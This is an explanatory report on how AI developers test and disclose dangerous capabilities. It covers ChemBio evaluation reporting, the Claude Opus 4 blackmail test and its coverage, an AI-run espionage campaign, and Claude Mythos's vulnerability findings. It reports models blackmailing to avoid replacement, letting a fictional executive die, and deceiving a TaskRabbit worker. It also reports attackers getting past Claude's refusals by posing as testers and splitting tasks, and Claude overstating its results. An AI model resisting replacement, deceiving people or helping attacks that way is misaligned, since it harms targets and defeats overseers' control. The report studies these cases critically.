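| 1. The ability tested and the threat it relates to | Weapons knowledge that could help people with basic science degrees |
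| 2. Scores that would show the ability is present or absent | Concern if the model at least matches experts on more than 80% of questions; no reason for choosing 80% |
| 3. A sample question and answer | None |
| 4. Number of questions | 33 |
| 5. Answer format and scoring | Open-ended answers, marked by hand; no rule for deciding when an answer beats "experts" |
| 6. Who wrote and checked the marking scheme | Deloitte staff wrote the questions; nothing on checking |
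| 7. Who marked the answers | "External experts", with no number or qualifications |
| 8. How they marked | A marking scheme for each question; nothing on whether markers knew which answers came from a model |
| 9. How far the markers agreed | "Low scoring reliability", with no figure |
| 10–12. For automatic marking: the model used, its instructions, and a check against other markers | Not applicable |
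| 13. Exact model version | Only the models' names |
| 14. Safeguards active during the test | Removed "when available"; unclear for this test |
| 15. Methods used to get the best performance | Search and research tools; no prompts or number of attempts |
| 16. Typical or best score | 17 of 33 |
| 17. Margin of error and number of runs | Neither in the text |
| 18. Results under other conditions | None |
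| 19. Who the human test-takers were | Three groups, described by degree; no numbers or recruitment method |
| 20. How the humans scored | No scores in the text |
| 21. The conditions under which they took the test | Only that it took place in summer 2024 |
| 22–23. If there was no human baseline: the reason and an alternative | Not applicable |
| 24. An overall conclusion tied to the evidence | Could not rule out the threshold, on mixed results |
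| 25. What would have proved that conclusion wrong | Limits for most single tests, none for the overall judgment |
| 26. A forecast for coming models | None |
| 27. Time allowed to study the results before release | Not given |
| 28. Disagreements about what the results mean | None reported |

Opus 4 gave better answers than experts on 17 of 33 questions, a result Anthropic called "well below the threshold of concern". But two equally good experts would each beat the other on about half the questions, so the result could mean that the model knew as much as people with doctorates in the field. If the model was compared with the best answers from a large group of experts, it was better than a typical expert. If it was compared with a low average, the result is less impressive. Anthropic did not say which comparison it used.

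Other companies' reports had similar gaps. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed and two colleagues (2025) applied STREAM to the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report included useful details that the others lacked, so the companies could improve their reports by copying one another. All three were weak on providing sample questions and on explaining how testers had elicited the models' best performance. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the industry association Frontier Model Forum, recommends much the same disclosures, including one example question with hazardous parts blacked out and a description of any human participants' expertise.

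STREAM does not fully cover uplift trials, which need further details such as how the researchers assigned people to groups. Missing details are also a problem outside biology. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 published results from AI tests of all kinds and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so there was no other party's result to compare it with.

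### Late and missing cards

Some models came out without a card. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published a short model card about three weeks later. It published a fuller account of its safety tests at the end of April, when people had been using the model for a month.

That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking a promise. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other companies had pledged to be open about how they tested their most advanced models. The letter, which the campaign group PauseAI organised, asked Google to commit to a timetable for publishing safety evaluations. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had checked the model. The Seoul pledge was voluntary, but some American states have since required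 publication by law.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly. The card appeared in August. In it xAI said that it had installed filters against requests related to biological and chemical weapons, but did not explain how they worked. Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and cyber risks but did not publish the results.

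A missing system card makes announcements harder to compare, though it is not evidence that a model is dangerous. Comparison is harder because the companies that publish the most also give critics and headline writers the most material. A reader who relied on news coverage in mid-2025 might have concluded that only Anthropic and OpenAI had worrying models.

### Trials with novices, on paper and in the laboratory

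Two trials published in early 2026 were more thorough than the companies' own tests of novices, and their results differed. In one, Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training models, and SecureBio, a biosecurity group that tests models, gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison.

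In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a laboratory trial in which 153 novices attempted practical tasks chosen to represent work with viruses. Of those who could use AI models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

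The laboratory result is better evidence than the written tests about the threat that the thresholds describe, because an attacker has to make something, not just write about it. It suggests that the large ratios from written tests, including Anthropic's 2.53, overstate how much models helped novices in practice in 2025. But it does not rule out a doubling, and so few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a real difference. The models also date from mid-2025.

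### The cards of 2026

OpenAI has kept its precautionary wording. In the GPT-5 system card of August 2025, it treated the model as High in biology, citing its decision on ChatGPT agent. A year later, in the *GPT-5.6 August Update*, it was still "treating" its new models that way. The High rating was an exception at first but is now normal for OpenAI's leading models, so readers can no longer learn much from it about how one release differs from the last.

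Anthropic's wording became stronger in the card for Claude Mythos Preview, in spring 2026. According to *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on that card, the model had probably crossed the threshold for help with known weapons. Anthropic nevertheless judged the risk of catastrophe to be low. It also shifted weight from pass-or-fail thresholds to an overall assessment of risk, partly because the model had reached the top of many of the tests. That is a reasonable response to tests that are no longer informative, but outsiders will find an overall judgment harder to check than a score.

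Other companies have set different thresholds. Samadi reports that Meta thought its Muse Spark model had probably reached the high-risk level in chemistry and biology before safeguards, and that the remaining risk was acceptable with safeguards in place. Google said that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached any of Google's critical levels. Because the companies' thresholds differ, these statements do not show that Meta's model is more capable in biology than Google's.

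Outside testers offer a partial remedy. SecureBio has published its own reports on models it tested before release, including GPT-5.5. Its public dashboard of biology results shows leading models scoring above human experts. But *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside testers often get days with a model instead of weeks. Two testers had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

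Once a company assumes that its model could help make a weapon, its case for release depends on safeguards, such as those that block some biology work in Claude Fable 5.1. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, warns that there is still no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them across companies.

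## The Claude Opus 4 blackmail test in the press, 2025

The blackmail test that dominated press coverage of Claude Opus 4 takes up only about half a page of the May 2025 system card. The test measured what Opus 4 tends to do, not a dangerous capability in the strict sense, since any model that can write an email can write a threatening one. The card and the news reports are all public, so a reader can check which reporters kept each of Anthropic's qualifications.

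### What the card described

Anthropic had Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company and let it read the company's emails. The emails implied that a new AI system would soon replace the model, and that the engineer in charge of the switch was having an extramarital affair. The system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work) told Opus 4 to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

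The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. Anthropic reported that it attempted blackmail in 84% of "rollouts" (complete runs of the test) when the emails described the new system as more capable but with the same values. Blackmail was more common when the emails implied that the new system had different values, and Opus 4 did it more often than earlier Claude models. Anthropic did not give figures for either comparison or say how many runs the 84% was based on.

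The next paragraph of the card gives the main caveat, which is that Opus 4 strongly preferred ethical ways of arguing for its survival, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. To get blackmail, the testers designed the scenario so that the model's only options were to blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. In its summary of the alignment tests, Anthropic called such extreme actions "rare and difficult to elicit", though more common than in earlier models. It added that the model almost never tried to hide these actions and that they did not seem to reflect a tendency in ordinary use. Anthropic concluded that its concerns about the model did not amount to a major new risk.

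"Rare" and "84%" are compatible because 84% is the rate of blackmail among models already placed in the test situation. The probability of blackmail in ordinary use is the probability that a model ends up in a situation like this one, which Anthropic did not measure, multiplied by the probability that it then resorts to blackmail. If, hypothetically, one deployment in a million put a model in this position, a rate of 84% would mean less than one case of blackmail per million deployments.

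### Sixteen models in June

Anthropic published a follow-up study in June, *Agentic Misalignment*, covering 16 models from several companies. In a blog post of the same name, Willison noted that Anthropic was keen to stress that the problem was not unique to its models. In the main blackmail scenario, the researchers gave each model the goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness. The model then read emails showing that the company was adopting a more global outlook, that it would replace the model, and that the executive responsible was hiding an affair.

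Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Either a threat of replacement or a clash of goals could be enough on its own to lead to harmful behavior. Telling the models outright not to do such things made blackmail less common but did not stop it. In a more extreme scenario, many models let an executive die in a server room by blocking an emergency alert.

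*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces passages in which Anthropic wrote that it knew of no case of this kind in real use. In the same passages, Anthropic described the behaviour in much stronger terms than it had in the May card. It wrote that models "independently and intentionally choose harmful actions" out of "deliberate strategic reasoning", not through confusion or error.

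### Five news reports

The table compares five reports from large news organisations: the BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed*, Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025), a staff report in Fortune (2025), Urbain's *AI is learning to lie, scheme, and threaten its creators* (2025) for the news agency AFP, and CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*.

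| Report | Did it state that the scenario was invented? | Did it state that the options were narrowed? | How often did the model resort to blackmail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC, May | Yes | Yes | "Often" |
| Axios, May | In part: "fictional emails about its creators" | No | "On multiple occasions" |
| Fortune, May | Yes, and "highly contrived" | Yes | "In most of these scenarios" |
| Urbain (AFP), June | Not for this case | No | Told as a single event |
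| CBS News, November | Yes, a "fake company" | Roughly: "few options" | No frequency given |

None of the five printed the 84% figure, but PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* put it in the headline, as "84% of rollouts", without mentioning a fictional company. A reader who doesn't know what a rollout is could easily think Claude blackmails people 84% of the time. Fortune's phrase "most of these scenarios" is also slightly inaccurate, because it suggests many different situations, whereas Anthropic's figure came from repeated runs of one kind of situation.

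The AFP story was the least faithful to the system card. Urbain wrote that, "under threat of being unplugged", Claude 4 "lashed back by blackmailing an engineer". Both the engineer and the threat were fictional. Much further down, the story explains that such behaviour appears only when researchers deliberately test models with extreme scenarios, but it never connects this to the blackmail. AFP sells its stories to other outlets, so the same account appeared in several places. Fortune added "during stress-testing scenarios" to the headline but left the opening unchanged. About five weeks earlier, Fortune had published one of the most careful accounts of the test.

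The BBC described the fictional company, the emails, the prompt about long-term consequences and the model's narrowed options in a few short paragraphs, so lack of space doesn't explain why other reports omitted them. The BBC's headline still implied that the model would resort to blackmail whenever someone told it that it was going to be removed.

PC Gamer's headline also reported that the model engaged in more strategic deception than any other Apollo Research had studied, but it left out that Apollo had tested an early version. Axios and Fortune both included that qualification. In most of its tests, Apollo had also told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost". Anthropic said the early version had severe problems with obeying harmful instructions. It believed it had largely fixed these before release, but it had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model, so readers had to take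 the improvement partly on trust.

### The clip of February 2026

The story resurfaced in February 2026 in a video from the 2025 Sydney Dialogue, a conference on technology and security. According to NDTV, Daisy McGregor, Anthropic's UK policy chief, told the audience that the model reacted in extreme ways if told it would be shut down, and that the company's published research showed it could resort to blackmail given the opportunity. She said yes when asked whether Claude had been ready to kill someone.

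The words "ready to kill someone" came from the event's host, but McGregor agreed, so people who shared the clip could present them as an admission by the company. The campaign group ControlAI posted the clip on X, where it reportedly drew 3.7 million views. Far fewer people may have watched it, because X counts a view whenever a post appears on someone's screen. Another post, which NDTV reproduced, began with "BREAKING" and said McGregor had "just revealed" that Claude was willing to blackmail and kill, though it mentioned that this had happened in testing. McGregor had in fact spoken the year before, and Anthropic had published the server-room result in June 2025.

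Headline writers turned OpenAI's hedged statement about GPT-2 into "too dangerous to release" on their own. This time, an Anthropic executive accepted the stronger wording on stage. Her answer has some basis in the server-room scenario, but listeners had no way of knowing that the person in danger was fictional.

### Was the model playing a part?

A week after the clip spread, the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus, who had spent months reporting on Anthropic for The New Yorker, discussed the test in an NPR interview, Texas Public Radio's *Do the people building the AI chatbot Claude understand what they've created?* (2026). He dismissed the idea that the test was a marketing ploy, arguing that the experiment really took place and that its result might put off companies that were thinking of letting Claude read their email. He took more seriously the objection that Claude had recognised the plot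 of a "kitschy '90s corporate thriller" and supplied the scene that usually comes next.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, raised a similar objection in July 2025 in *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025). The paper reviews research on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, and compares it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes and rarely asked what else might explain them. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

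Summerfield and colleagues thought that many scheming studies prompt models in much the same way. Anthropic acknowledged in its supplementary material that the blackmail scenario ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and put the model under strong pressure. The study therefore showed that models can produce blackmail, but gave little evidence of how likely they are to do it elsewhere. Some of the alarm in this field also comes from the story built around a test. Nobody worries if a model instructed to recommend one dessert wavers after learning that another is better. When researchers find the same wavering between completing a task and shutting down, they report that the model resists shutdown.

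An anecdote from an earlier system card had also grown as people repeated it. In its GPT-4 card, OpenAI reported that the model had pretended to be blind so that a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit would solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep machines out of websites. People who retell the story often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model.

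Summerfield and colleagues also objected to Anthropic's description of models as "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions in pursuit of their goals", because a model can play many roles and may have no settled character behind them. Playing a harmful role convincingly does not show a wish to cause harm. Some of the loaded language in the press came from Anthropic. CBS News told its audience that Claude has no thoughts or feelings, then reported that Anthropic's researchers had found patterns of activity inside it that they identified as "panic".

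The word "blackmail" itself seems fair, however, because a threatening email could do the same damage to its recipient whether or not the model that wrote it wanted anything. Lewis-Kraus reports that Anthropic responded similarly to the thriller objection, agreeing that Claude was following the conventions of a genre but saying this was still worrying in a system that can act in the real world.

Defenders also argue that a stress test is supposed to be extreme. Car makers drive cars into walls to learn how they fail, and nobody reads the results as an accident rate. In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the point of the work was to find places where models behave very badly. He thought the main danger of an unrealistic scenario was that the model would notice and play along with the test. If it misbehaved anyway, he considered that worse than misbehaviour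 in a realistic scenario.

This argument supports running the test, but it is a poor defense of quoting 84% or 96% without the conditions. The rates are informative for comparing models, because a model that blackmails less often than its predecessor in an identical scenario has changed in some way. Anthropic told CBS News that Claude no longer attempted blackmail when retested after the company made changes.

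There is also some evidence against the idea that Claude was only acting. In one variation of the June study, the researchers asked Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. It blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. Lewis-Kraus describes a pseudonymous critic who rebuilt the scenario in much more realistic detail, expecting the blackmail to disappear, and found just as much of it. The critic came to think that such behaviour was more common than Anthropic's caveats had suggested, though something in the original set-up might have carried over into the new versions. If the critic is right, "rare and difficult to elicit", which some reporters left out, was the least reliable of those caveats.

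In May 2026 Anthropic traced the behaviour to fiction about evil AI in the model's training data, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026). This supports the thriller explanation, but it isn't reassuring, because a model that has learned how such stories go may continue one in a real office if the emails look similar.

### Did Anthropic disclose the result?

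By the ordinary standards of research, Anthropic disclosed the blackmail finding openly. It appears in the main text of the Claude Opus 4 system card, although at least one commentator complained in 2026 that Anthropic had buried it in footnotes. The summary of the alignment chapter also mentions blackmail, and says in the same sentence that it occurred when ethical means were unavailable. Reporters found the result within a day. The card was still hard for other readers to use. Simon Willison noted that it was nearly three times as long as its predecessor, and he could not find a web page introducing it.

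Anthropic also wanted people to retell this result. Willison (2026) quotes a member of its alignment team telling Lewis-Kraus that the point of the exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers", with results "visceral enough to land with people". That fits the alarm reading better than the marketing one. It also makes Anthropic partly responsible for the version most people heard, because a company that designs a finding to be memorable can expect people to repeat the affair and the threat more than the experimental conditions.

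Publishing a result in a long document lets specialists check it but doesn't inform a public that will never open the document. One sentence would have covered the essentials: in an invented scenario where the model's only options were blackmail or being replaced, it chose blackmail in 84% of runs. Anthropic could not make editors print that sentence, but its executives could have said it whenever someone asked them about the test, including on stage in Sydney.

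## Anthropic's report of an AI-run spying campaign, 2025

On November 13, 2025, Anthropic announced in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to do most of the work of a spying campaign against real organisations. Six months earlier, the company had published the blackmail test, in which Claude threatened a fictional engineer. Critics of that test could rebuild the scenario and run it again, but the evidence for the spying campaign was in Anthropic's own logs, and the company published very little of it.

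### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and spent the next ten days working out its extent, banning accounts and notifying victims. The attackers targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions but gave no exact number. The trade publication SC Media put the success rate at roughly 10% to 17%, which would mean three to five break-ins. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, one of the most detailed news reports, nevertheless opened by saying that Anthropic had claimed at least 30 breaches.

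The attackers built a software framework that handed out jobs to many copies of Claude. After a person chose a target, Claude surveyed the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. When it got in, it collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy. People decided when to move from surveying to attacking, whether to use the stolen passwords, and which data to take. Claude's training should have led it to refuse, but the attackers got around this by pretending to be security firms testing defenses and by splitting the work into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

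The most repeated figure was that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic estimated this from the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity, but did not publish the calculation or explain what counted as a unit of work. The choice of unit makes a large difference. In one of Anthropic's two worked examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. Measured by time, the human share in these examples was only about 3% to 5%.

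However, those times don't include building the framework. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that people had built it and that this was the hardest part. Anthropic could also see only what the attackers did through Claude, so any work they did elsewhere would be missing from its logs.

Anthropic published a shorter, less careful blog post alongside the full report. According to the report, Claude carried out 80% to 90% of "tactical operations", while the post said 80% to 90% of "the campaign". Anthropic also admitted in the report that Claude "frequently overstated findings" and sometimes made up data, but the post said such errors happened only "occasionally". Claude claimed to have passwords that didn't work, and presented public information as important discoveries. The attackers had to check Claude's results, which Anthropic called an obstacle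 to fully autonomous attacks.

The post also seriously misstated the speed of the attack, originally giving it as "thousands of requests per second". The next day Anthropic changed this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second" and added a dated correction at the bottom of the page. The original figure was at least hundreds of times too high. The corrected rate is still too fast for a person at a keyboard but ordinary for a simple script, so it is evidence of automation, but not evidence that an AI was making the decisions.

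### What a threat report is for

Security companies publish threat reports so that other organisations can check whether the same attackers have broken into their networks. The most useful part is usually a list of indicators of compromise. These are technical traces that defenders can search for in their own records, such as the network addresses the attackers used or the digital fingerprints of their malicious files. Defenders also expect enough detail about the attackers' methods to write new detection rules, and some grounds for any accusation against a government.

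| What defenders look for | What Anthropic published in November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Indicators of compromise | None |
| Methods | Six phases of the attack, in general terms |
| Tools | Broad types of open-source tool, mostly without names |
| Evidence about who did it | "High confidence" that China sponsored the group, without reasons |
| Victims | Types of organisation, in "multiple countries" |
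| The AI's instructions and failures | Types of error, but no prompts or error rates |
| Advice for defenders | Try using AI for defense |

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that "in terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report". He added that the attackers used only off-the-shelf methods, which defenders could already detect. An information security consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value". BleepingComputer, a security news site, reported that another researcher, Daniel Card, had called it "marketing guff". Anthropic did not answer the site's technical questions.

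Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attack but said outsiders could not tell which tasks the AI had sped up and which standard tools could have done just as well. They also didn't know how often people had intervened or how reliable Claude's output had been. Without those details, a reader can't work out how much Claude added to what the attackers could already do.

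TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes Dan Tentler, the founder of the security company Phobos Group, refusing to believe that attackers can make models "jump through hoops that nobody else can". This objection is weaker, because the attackers spread their work over many accounts so that each copy of Claude saw only a fragment. A professional who is refused help with a whole attack in one conversation has not run the same test.

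Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese spies would choose an American product whose maker was likely to catch them. She suggested that they wanted the US government to notice. Anthropic later offered a simpler explanation, that Claude was better than anything they could get in China.

Klein gave CyberScoop some of the reasons for blaming China. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. The overlap in infrastructure is probably the strongest evidence, since office hours are easy to fake, but Anthropic kept the details private. SC Media noted at the time that no government intelligence agency had publicly backed the accusation.

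### Why a company might withhold the traces

Anthropic had collected indicators of compromise. Klein said it had shared them with technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but did not want to make them public.

There are good reasons to leave out indicators and other technical details. Attackers read threat reports too, and could use a published list to see which servers to abandon. Technical details can identify a victim that would rather stay anonymous, and other people could copy the prompts that fooled Claude. But a company with weak evidence could give the same reasons. Beaumont suspected that Anthropic had left out the indicators because they would have shown that existing defenses were good enough. Security companies routinely publish indicators despite these risks, so Anthropic should have given readers a fuller explanation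 than Klein's.

Publishing the indicators could have helped outsiders confirm that the attacks took place and test the link to China. It would not have settled the argument about AI, because a network address can't show whether a person or a model chose the next command. To check the 80% to 90% estimate, someone outside Anthropic would have to read a good sample of the logs and count the human decisions. The company could allow that without publishing anything dangerous.

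### The response in Washington

Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, reacted on the day of the announcement, before Anthropic corrected the request rate and before most of the criticism appeared. The news site Common Dreams used his words as the headline of Reed (2025), *‘Wake the F Up. This Is Going to Destroy Us’*. Murphy wanted tougher regulation of AI.

Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, objected to Murphy's reaction. According to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, he accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to frighten people into supporting strict rules. He thought the real aim was to shut out open models, which anyone can download and run. LeCun had an interest too, because Meta had released many of its models openly. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had also accused Anthropic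 of using fear to shape regulation in its favour.

On November 26 the House Homeland Security Committee asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to testify, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025) first reported. The committee described the operation as "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous" in the headline of *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025).

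A week later, two senators, a Democrat and a Republican, described the operation less carefully. Hassan and Ernst (2025) wrote to the national cyber director that Claude had carried out 80% to 90% of it "without any human involvement", leaving out Claude's errors and the points where people had to give approval. But they also asked questions that might have produced some official confirmation, such as when Anthropic had told the government, which agencies were investigating, and whether the group had attacked any US agencies.

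Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, testified under oath on December 17. The committee's transcript, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), includes his written statement, which was more careful than the blog post. Graham acknowledged that the models had "frequently hallucinated", that at several points the attack could not proceed without a person, and that it had used no fundamentally new techniques. His preliminary estimate was that Claude had let one operator do the work of a ten-person team. He also said Anthropic had detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack.

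Most of the legislators preferred the stronger version. Josh Brecheen, who chaired one of the two subcommittees, said the case showed that complex attacks could run with "little to no human interaction". Seth Magaziner described the campaign as the first AI-powered cyberattack by the Chinese government "against our country". Andy Ogles, who chaired the other subcommittee, called it an intentional attack to undermine the United States. Graham's statement had described the targets as "foreign governments and global companies", and Anthropic had not said publicly how many were American.

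Magaziner pressed Graham on why detection had taken two weeks, but nobody asked how Anthropic had arrived at its figure of 80% to 90%, or why it had published no indicators. Several members used the case to support positions on other issues. Magaziner cited it against the Trump administration's decision to let Nvidia sell advanced AI chips to China, and Brecheen used it to call for faster sharing of threat information.

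Anthropic used it in the same way. Graham asked Congress to give the government's AI testing centre a permanent legal basis, to set up better channels for sharing threat intelligence, and to keep advanced chips out of China. These requests fit the alarm reading of the announcement, but they give little support to LeCun's more specific charge, because Graham did not ask for restrictions on open models.

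### What later evidence supports

There was already some independent evidence in 2025 that AI could do this kind of work. Researchers at New York University had used a public version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. Michael Coates, a security investor who testified alongside Graham, cited a new Stanford study in which an AI agent beat nine out of ten professional testers at finding weaknesses in a live network.

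Royal Hansen of Google told the same hearing that his company had found malicious software that uses a language model during an attack, for example to rewrite its own code and avoid detection. He said in his spoken testimony that attackers were "deploying" such software, but in his written statement he described them as "experimenting" with it. Google's finding concerned a different technique from the one Anthropic had described, but it came from another company that observes attackers itself.

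Anthropic reported many more cases in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). It wrote that the method it had documented in November 2025 had since spread to every class of attacker it investigated, including suspected state spies, criminal gangs and a lone political activist. In most of the operations, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed what it had stolen. Some attackers had also used Claude to find previously unknown software flaws, whereas the 2025 campaign used familiar techniques. Anthropic said it had picked the most notable cases, so they do not show how common such attacks are.

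These reports also come from Anthropic, but other evidence supports part of one case. Anthropic described a Russian-linked espionage group that hijacked hotel wifi to reach its victims, and noted that Microsoft had published its own report on the method in July 2026. Anthropic also said its identification of the group matched others' public reporting. This evidence makes it much harder to dismiss the cases as inventions, but it does not show how much of the work AI did, and it concerns a different group from the one Anthropic exposed in 2025.

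Anthropic's general warning of November 2025 has therefore held up better than its estimate of 80% to 90% for the original campaign. Anthropic had predicted that less experienced and less well-funded groups would be able to mount large attacks with AI, and its 2026 cases are consistent with that prediction. The estimate still depends on Anthropic's reading of its own logs.

Anthropic also published indicators of compromise, including network addresses, for several of the groups in the 2026 report, as its critics had wanted the year before. Such lists may be less useful than they used to be. The Russian-linked group had set up AI agents to test its malware against security products and keep rebuilding it until they no longer detected it.

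## Claude Mythos Preview, 2026: the announcement and the tests of its claims

On April 7, 2026, five months after its report on the spying campaign, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so skilled at breaking into software that the company would not put it on general sale. Anthropic again kept most of its evidence private, because software makers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws that Mythos had found. But it explained several examples in detail and let outside testers use the model, which allowed independent checks of some of its claims.

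News of the model had got out in March, when Fortune obtained an early draft of the launch post that had leaked from Anthropic's systems. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* (2026) quotes a purported copy of the draft, which describes the model as "very expensive for us to serve". The newsletter could not confirm that the copy was genuine, though the text resembled Fortune's description. If the phrase is Anthropic's, the company had a reason other than safety to limit access.

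### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

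Anthropic wrote that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. It said Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. The company's security researchers were more careful, writing in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) that they were "unable to state with certainty" how severe most of these flaws were. Human experts had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them.

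People soon described Mythos as "too dangerous to release", as they had GPT-2. Anthropic had put it more mildly, writing that it did not plan to make this model generally available and hoped to release models of the same class once it had better safeguards. But the phrase was a fair paraphrase this time, because Anthropic did give the danger as its reason.

The system card was 244 pages long, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* (2026), and was the first that Anthropic had published for a model it was not selling. Anthropic chose to hold the model back, and explained in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this. The choice may well have been wise, but outsiders had no capability threshold, fixed in advance, from which to tell what had triggered the restriction or what would end it.

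### The showcase results

Anthropic put a program and its source code in a sealed container, gave Mythos a short prompt essentially asking it to find a security flaw, and let it work. Mythos read the code, identified possible flaws, and ran the program to test them. To avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times, Anthropic started each copy of the model on a different file, beginning with the files Claude had rated most likely to contain interesting flaws. Another copy of Mythos then checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

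The oldest flaw Mythos Preview found was a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When OpenBSD sends data over the internet, the other computer reports which bytes have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. Each new report can delete gaps from the list or add one at the end. OpenBSD checked the end of each reported range but not the start, so an attacker could send a start about two billion away from any real value.

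OpenBSD compared two such numbers by subtracting one from the other and checking the sign of the result. When the numbers are two billion apart, the result no longer fits in the space the computer sets aside for it, and the sign flips. The false start therefore appeared to be both below the gap and above everything received so far, which should be impossible. OpenBSD then deleted the only gap on its list, tried to attach a new one to the entry it had just deleted, and crashed.

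An attacker could use this flaw to crash a machine remotely, but not to take it over. It was the most serious result of about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, which together cost just under $20,000. Willison (2026) confirmed part of this account from public records in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. He found the patch, which OpenBSD had published on March 25 as a "reliability fix", and traced the surrounding code back 27 years.

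The most quoted comparison in the announcement came from a test on Firefox. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, had found a set of flaws in Firefox 147 that Mozilla fixed in the next version. Anthropic then tested whether its models could turn those flaws into working attacks on the old version. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos succeeded 181 times. The system card reports 250 trials, so Mythos succeeded about 72% of the time.

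The target, however, was only the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, without the sandbox that isolates web pages from the rest of the computer. Carlini and colleagues disclosed this in a footnote. Anthropic added in the system card that almost every successful run had relied on the same two flaws. Understanding AI pointed out that when the testers removed those two, Mythos still beat the older models but mostly made only partial progress. The figure of 181 therefore counts successful attempts that mostly used the same flaws, and none of them could have taken over an ordinary Firefox user's computer without further work.

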